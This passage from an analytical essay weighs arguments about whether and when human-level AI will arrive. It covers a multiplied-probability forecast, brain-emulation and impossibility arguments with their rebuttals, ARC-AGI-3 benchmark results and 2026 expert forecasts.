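| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
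| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| Product | 0.4% |

The result surprises people because none of these figures except the 16% looks extreme. For ten equally likely steps to have a 10% chance of all succeeding, each must have about an 80% chance. For a 50% chance overall, each must have about a 93% chance.

The answer is low partly because of the definition used. If human-level AI means a machine that does cognitive work, it needs neither robots nor a vast supply of chips. Removing those two steps raises the product to 1.4%, which is still very low.

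Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid the simplest version of the fallacy, because they stated that each estimate was conditional. But several of the steps seem to share causes. A better algorithm might learn faster and also need less computing, so success at the first step should raise the probabilities of the second and third. Their estimates for robots and chips were supposed to assume that AI already learned faster than people and worked for less than $25 an hour. Companies would then have an enormous incentive to build more robots and chips, and could use the AI to help design them, so 60% for robots and 46% for chips look rather low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reasonably answer that factories take years to build, so if the earlier steps succeeded only in 2040, there would be little time left.

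No step has been settled as of October 2026, and most of the forecast period is still to come. The estimates for running costs and for chips and power have been tested the most. Since 2023, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply, and companies have greatly increased their spending on chips and data centres. Both developments support a higher figure than the paper gave, but neither step is complete, because no AI does nearly all human work at any price, and production would have to keep growing. AI systems have also become much more capable, which is relevant to the first two steps, but people can still reasonably dispute whether current methods are enough to complete those steps. There is much less evidence about cheap, general-purpose robots.

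None of the five possible derailments has stopped progress in the first three years or so, but this changes the forecast only slightly. The paper gave them a combined 62% chance of derailing progress over 20 years. If the risk was spread evenly, three years without a derailment lower it to about 56% for the remaining 17, which raises the overall forecast from 0.40% to 0.46%.

Revising the probabilities of the technical steps could change the estimate far more. Someone who was now sure of the first three and left the other seven unchanged would get 10%, or 38% if they were also sure of robots and chips. To get above 38%, they would have to disagree with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about wars, regulation and the other derailments, and progress in AI research gives little evidence about those.

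## Human-level AI: objections to the argument from the brain

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 60% chance that people would invent the algorithms for transformative AI by 2043. Some critics would put the figure near zero for any date. They accept that brains are intelligent but deny that anyone could get a computer to match them, and a few claim to have a mathematical proof of this.

### The emulation argument

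In the same 2010 paper as the argument from evolution, Chalmers gave a more direct argument from the brain to AI:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.

In Chalmers's argument, a machine is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. He concluded that human-level AI will exist within centuries unless one of the defeaters mentioned earlier occurs.

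The brain's existence mainly supports the first premise. The brain is a working example of intelligence, and biologists have found that, like the heart or the liver, it consists of parts that obey laws. The third premise is nearly true by definition, since an emulation that behaved like an intelligent person would count as AI if we judge intelligence by behaviour.

The brain's existence gives very little support to the second premise, just as the Sun's existence didn't show that people could confine a plasma. Chalmers defended the premise by saying that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as we like, and that our understanding of biological machines keeps improving. But a simulation that is possible in principle might need more computing power than people will ever have. Our improving understanding is better evidence for a forecast, although progress may be slow. The neuroscientists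 surveyed about memory gave an even chance that someone will have emulated a human brain by about 2125, which is still within Chalmers's "centuries".

Each of the three premises has well-known critics. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued against the first using Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Lucas thought a person could see that such a statement was true, so no rule-following machine could match a person. The usual reply is that the person would first have to know that the rules are consistent, and people can't generally know this about rules as complicated as those in their own heads. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus opposed the second premise, arguing that no computer could emulate human thought. Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm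 can reproduce, and Dreyfus denied that human thought consists of following explicit rules.

Chalmers replied that AI doesn't have to be a conventional computer program. If Penrose is right, engineers could try to build a device that uses the same quantum processes. If Dreyfus is right, they could use networks of simple units instead of explicit rules, as most AI developers now do. On this view human-level AI is still possible, but the case that people will build it soon may be weaker, because if Penrose is right, decades of progress with ordinary computers have been on the wrong kind of machine.

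John Searle and Ned Block, also philosophers, challenged the third premise by arguing that a system could reproduce a person's behaviour without having a mind. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether a machine can do cognitive tasks as well as a human. The remaining objection is that the brain isn't a machine because something nonphysical influences it. Chalmers saw little evidence for this but did not consider the matter settled. If the objection were correct, the brain would still be a natural example of intelligence, but perhaps one that people have no way to build.

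### Predicting one brain and building another

Critics who compare the brain to a double pendulum are right that small errors ruin long predictions. If the error in a simulation grows tenfold every second, measuring the starting position a million times more precisely adds only six seconds of useful prediction. Critics make the same point with the *n-body problem*, which is to work out how several objects move under one another's gravity. There is a simple formula for two objects but generally none for three or more, and many of those arrangements are chaotic. They argue that if the motion of three objects is this hard to predict, nobody will ever calculate the behaviour of 86 billion neurons.

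But as with the pendulum, engineers could build another system of the right kind without being able to predict what a particular one will do. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but if it keeps running, it produces realistic rain, storms and seasons. Likewise, the emulation argument requires only that an emulated brain show approximately the same patterns of behaviour as the original. An emulated chess player might choose a different move from the original and still play just as well.

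Brains seem to tolerate a lot of variation. Random molecular motion slightly alters the signals in neurons, so a brain that considers the same question twice won't go through exactly the same states. No two people have the same wiring, yet billions of people can hold a conversation. Since human intelligence survives these differences, it would be surprising if the rounding errors in a careful simulation destroyed it.

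A simulation could still fail because it left out something every working brain has, such as a chemical process the modellers thought unimportant. More precise arithmetic would not fix that. Researchers would have to find the missing process by experiment, and the chaotic behaviour of brains gives little reason to think researchers couldn't find it.

### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility claim

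Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith made a more ambitious case in their 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They compared building human-level AI to building a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of the book, set out their argument in steps, of which these are the main ones:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
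3. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system in this way.
4. Human-level AI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if its behaviour depends on much more of its history than the last step or two, and if averages can't describe it without losing information. They argue that no statistical model can reliably predict such a system, and that the errors of an approximate model grow exponentially.

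Rapaport objects that "impossible" in the third step could mean either that nobody currently knows a suitable mathematical method or that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second but give evidence only for the first. They write that complex systems don't fit "any known type of mathematical model", and accept that mathematicians will discover new types. They reply that a sufficiently large advance is impossible, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. But two physicists' doubts don't prove this, and hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, which was later developed.

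Mathematicians have proved some things impossible. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. He assumed that such a program existed and derived a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith use this result to illustrate what they mean by mathematical impossibility, but they offer no comparable proof about the brain.

The second step also looks weak, because people manage without perfect models. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't have it. Rapaport suggests comparing the number of serious accidents instead. People also understand language with only a rough idea of what a speaker knows and wants, though they sometimes miss a pun. The brain shows that a physical system with limited knowledge can cope with a very complicated world,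 so the lack of a perfect model can't by itself prevent a machine from doing so.

Someone who insists on emulating the brain is like an early aircraft designer who insisted on flapping wings. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

Landgrebe and Smith had also argued that nobody could begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Rapaport observed in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he thought it understood nothing. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that chatbots still fail in some conversations, but people do too.

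None of this establishes that human-level AI is feasible. Rapaport likens Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough. This is a fair criticism of their logic, but someone still has to find a method that works. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that no known method can model the brain adequately, that is some reason to expect human-level AI later, but not to conclude that it will never be built.

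### A theorem about learning human behaviour

Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, the cognitive and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have a theorem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they claim to prove that nobody can create human-like or human-level intelligence by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

In a thought experiment, an engineer called Dr Ingenia has an unlimited supply of examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. More complicated situations need longer strings. The examples contain no mistakes, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including one that nobody has invented yet. Ingenia must find a program that responds to situations as people might and fits in the available computer memory.

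The standard for success is very low. If 5% of the possible responses to each situation are human-like, a program that picks responses at random will choose a human-like one 5% of the time. Ingenia's program only has to beat 5% by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get longer. The learning method doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt.

#### What "intractable" means

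Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. A problem that takes *n*² steps at size *n* takes 10,000 steps at size 100. A problem that takes 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰ at the same size, and a computer that did a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to finish. At size 110, it would need about 40 million years.

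Many problems have answers that are easy to check but seem hard to find. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, which seems to require trying many possibilities. Problems whose answers are quick to check form a class called NP, and problems that are quick to solve form a class called P. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, and so have no quick general solution, but nobody has proved it. The theorem about Ingenia depends on an assumption of this kind.

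#### How the proof works

The proof by van Rooij and colleagues has five steps:

1. Consider a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone provides strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and guarantees that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss. The puzzle is to say which.
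2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable.
3. Suppose that a fast method for Ingenia's task existed. Give it the data from the puzzle, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
4. Run the method several times and test the resulting programs on new strings. If the best one clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
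5. This would solve the puzzle quickly, contradicting step 2. So no fast method for Ingenia's task exists.

The theorem is consistent with the existence of human brains, so pointing to brains doesn't rebut it. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thought is a form of computation, so they accept that at least one program produces human behaviour and that human-level AI is physically possible. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. But they deny that anyone could feasibly find such a program, or a rough match for it, by learning from data.

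Some critics conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human in casual use but fails rigorous tests.

#### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the third step. The strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, so the proof needs a learning method that works on all such patterns. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, so it could succeed at that task and fail at Perfect-vs-Chance without contradiction. The theorem shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern of this kind, which computer scientists have known in general terms since the 1980s.

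He shows how much the proof would rule out by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that nobody can train a program to label those photographs, although researchers did so in 2012. It would even show that nobody can train a program to tell dark images from light ones. The mistake is like concluding that today's sudoku is unsolvable because sudoku in general gets very hard as the grid grows.

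Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People usually follow grammar when they speak and the rules when they play chess, and a learning method can use such regularities. For example, the designers of many image-recognition networks build in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Computer scientists call a built-in assumption like this an *inductive bias*. Nobody knows whether people will find one that suits human behaviour as a whole, and Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved they can't.

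#### Attempts to rescue the theorem

Supporters of the theorem might reply that human behaviour does contain arbitrary patterns. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything that a computer can. People could therefore carry out an encryption method whose results look random to anyone who lacks the key. Guerzhoy answers that if the examples include the person's working, the pattern may become easier to learn. If the examples leave out the working and the key, no machine could learn to predict the results, but no other person could either, so a machine that failed at this would be no less intelligent than a human.

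In later papers, members of the same group still treat the theorem as proof that training can't reach human-level thinking. They add that careful tests, or even common-sense questions, are enough to expose today's systems as decoys. They may be right about many of those systems, but a list of failures doesn't show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as an arbitrary pattern, which the proof requires.

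The 2024 paper also rejects modelling abilities such as language and perception separately and then combining them. If the modelling and the combining were both tractable, the whole task would be too, which would contradict the theorem. This argument assumes that the theorem applies to human behaviour, so it doesn't answer Guerzhoy.

A machine could also reach human-level ability without behaving like a human. A chess program can beat any person without predicting which moves a person would make. Developers can train an AI system by rewarding correct answers instead of having it copy people, so even a valid proof about copying human behaviour wouldn't rule out human-level AI.

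The theorem also fits poorly with what trained systems already do. If it applied to human behaviour, no learning method could do even slightly better than chance once situations became complicated enough. Yet language models predict the next word of unfamiliar human writing far better than chance. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem. But the theorem therefore can't show at what size the difficulty becomes prohibitive, so it can't support a claim about the next few decades.

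Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from the origin of humans. Physical processes on Earth produced people who use language. If producing such beings is intractable, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ than to believe in such an event. This argument is too quick, because the selection effect described earlier could explain why we observe such an event. Evolution also didn't learn from examples of human behaviour, so it isn't a counterexample to the 2024 theorem. But the argument does give some reason to doubt that no physical process could produce human-level intelligence efficiently.

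These claimed proofs should therefore only slightly lower a person's credence that human-level AI is feasible. Suppose that credence is 0.9, and the person then gives a 5% chance that a repaired version of the theorem rules out human-level AI. By the earlier formula for unsound arguments, the new credence is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

### What AI systems now show directly

In 2010 Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for human-level AI. He would have been surprised to see it within three decades, though he gave it a somewhat better than even chance before 2100. Computers had provided few convincing examples of general intelligence, so people who thought human-level AI was feasible had to rely heavily on the brain as evidence.

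AI systems now hold conversations, write software and solve difficult mathematical problems, which partially demonstrates that human-level AI is possible. Developers achieved this mostly through machine learning and without emulating a human brain, so the most doubtful premise of the emulation argument matters less than it did.

Direct evidence makes the brain less important to the estimate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one person gives human-level AI an 80% chance of being feasible because brains exist, while another thinks brains are no evidence about computers and gives it 20%. Both then see AI systems do things that they consider ten times as likely if human-level AI is feasible as if it isn't. The first person's estimate rises to 98% and the second's to 71%, which shrinks the gap caused by their disagreement about the brain from 60 percentage points to 27. The ratio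 of ten is debatable, since today's systems could succeed at many tasks and still lack something essential.

ARC-AGI-3 is a recent test designed to be hard to pass by recalling training data. Players have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by exploring them, without instructions. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best AI system scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March. In September, it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard test setup.

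On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with a different setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The standard result is better for comparing models because its setup isn't tailored to one company's system. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that the model was human-level AI.

The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months is strong evidence that AI systems can deal with unfamiliar problems. It is weaker evidence that they can do human work in general, because developers can focus on a famous test. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years, and that test material sometimes leaks into training data.

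### The sceptics' current case and expert forecasts

Many sceptics now argue that current methods will fall short, not that human-level AI is impossible. In a 2026 paper, Guerzhoy sorted sceptical arguments about language models by the limitation they involve. A large number rested on the claim that a model could in principle represent the necessary mechanism but couldn't learn it from a feasible amount of data. He put the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument in this group. LeCun thinks an intelligent system needs an internal model of how the world behaves, and doubts that language models have one.

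LeCun still considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He has proposed other designs for intelligent machines, so his position is compatible with the argument from the brain. Similarly, someone in 1890 could have expected people to fly, but not with flapping machines.

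Sceptics can also point to work that AI systems do badly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. This is only two cases, and newer models have appeared since, but the results suggest that a system can be skilled at the separate parts of a job without producing work an expert would accept.

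In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a demanding version of human-level AI, a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for people with strong forecasting records. Someone who held both median expert views would give about a 40% chance by 2050.

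The experts answered in April and May, before the September result on ARC-AGI-3. The institute has said recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In late July, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032, though Metaculus used a different definition. Sarma and colleagues report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect human-level AI within one to four years, though those leaders have a commercial interest in the answer.

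Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems could do, and his method gave only a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100. Moving from 20% to the panel's 80% would take evidence 16 times as likely if human-level AI arrives by 2100 as if it doesn't. The definitions differ, so this is only a rough guide to how much the experts' other evidence has changed their estimate.

The median expert's remaining 20% has to cover the possibility that human-level AI is infeasible, as well as catastrophes, bans, slow progress and disagreement about whether a system qualifies. That expert must therefore put the chance of infeasibility below 20%, and probably well below.
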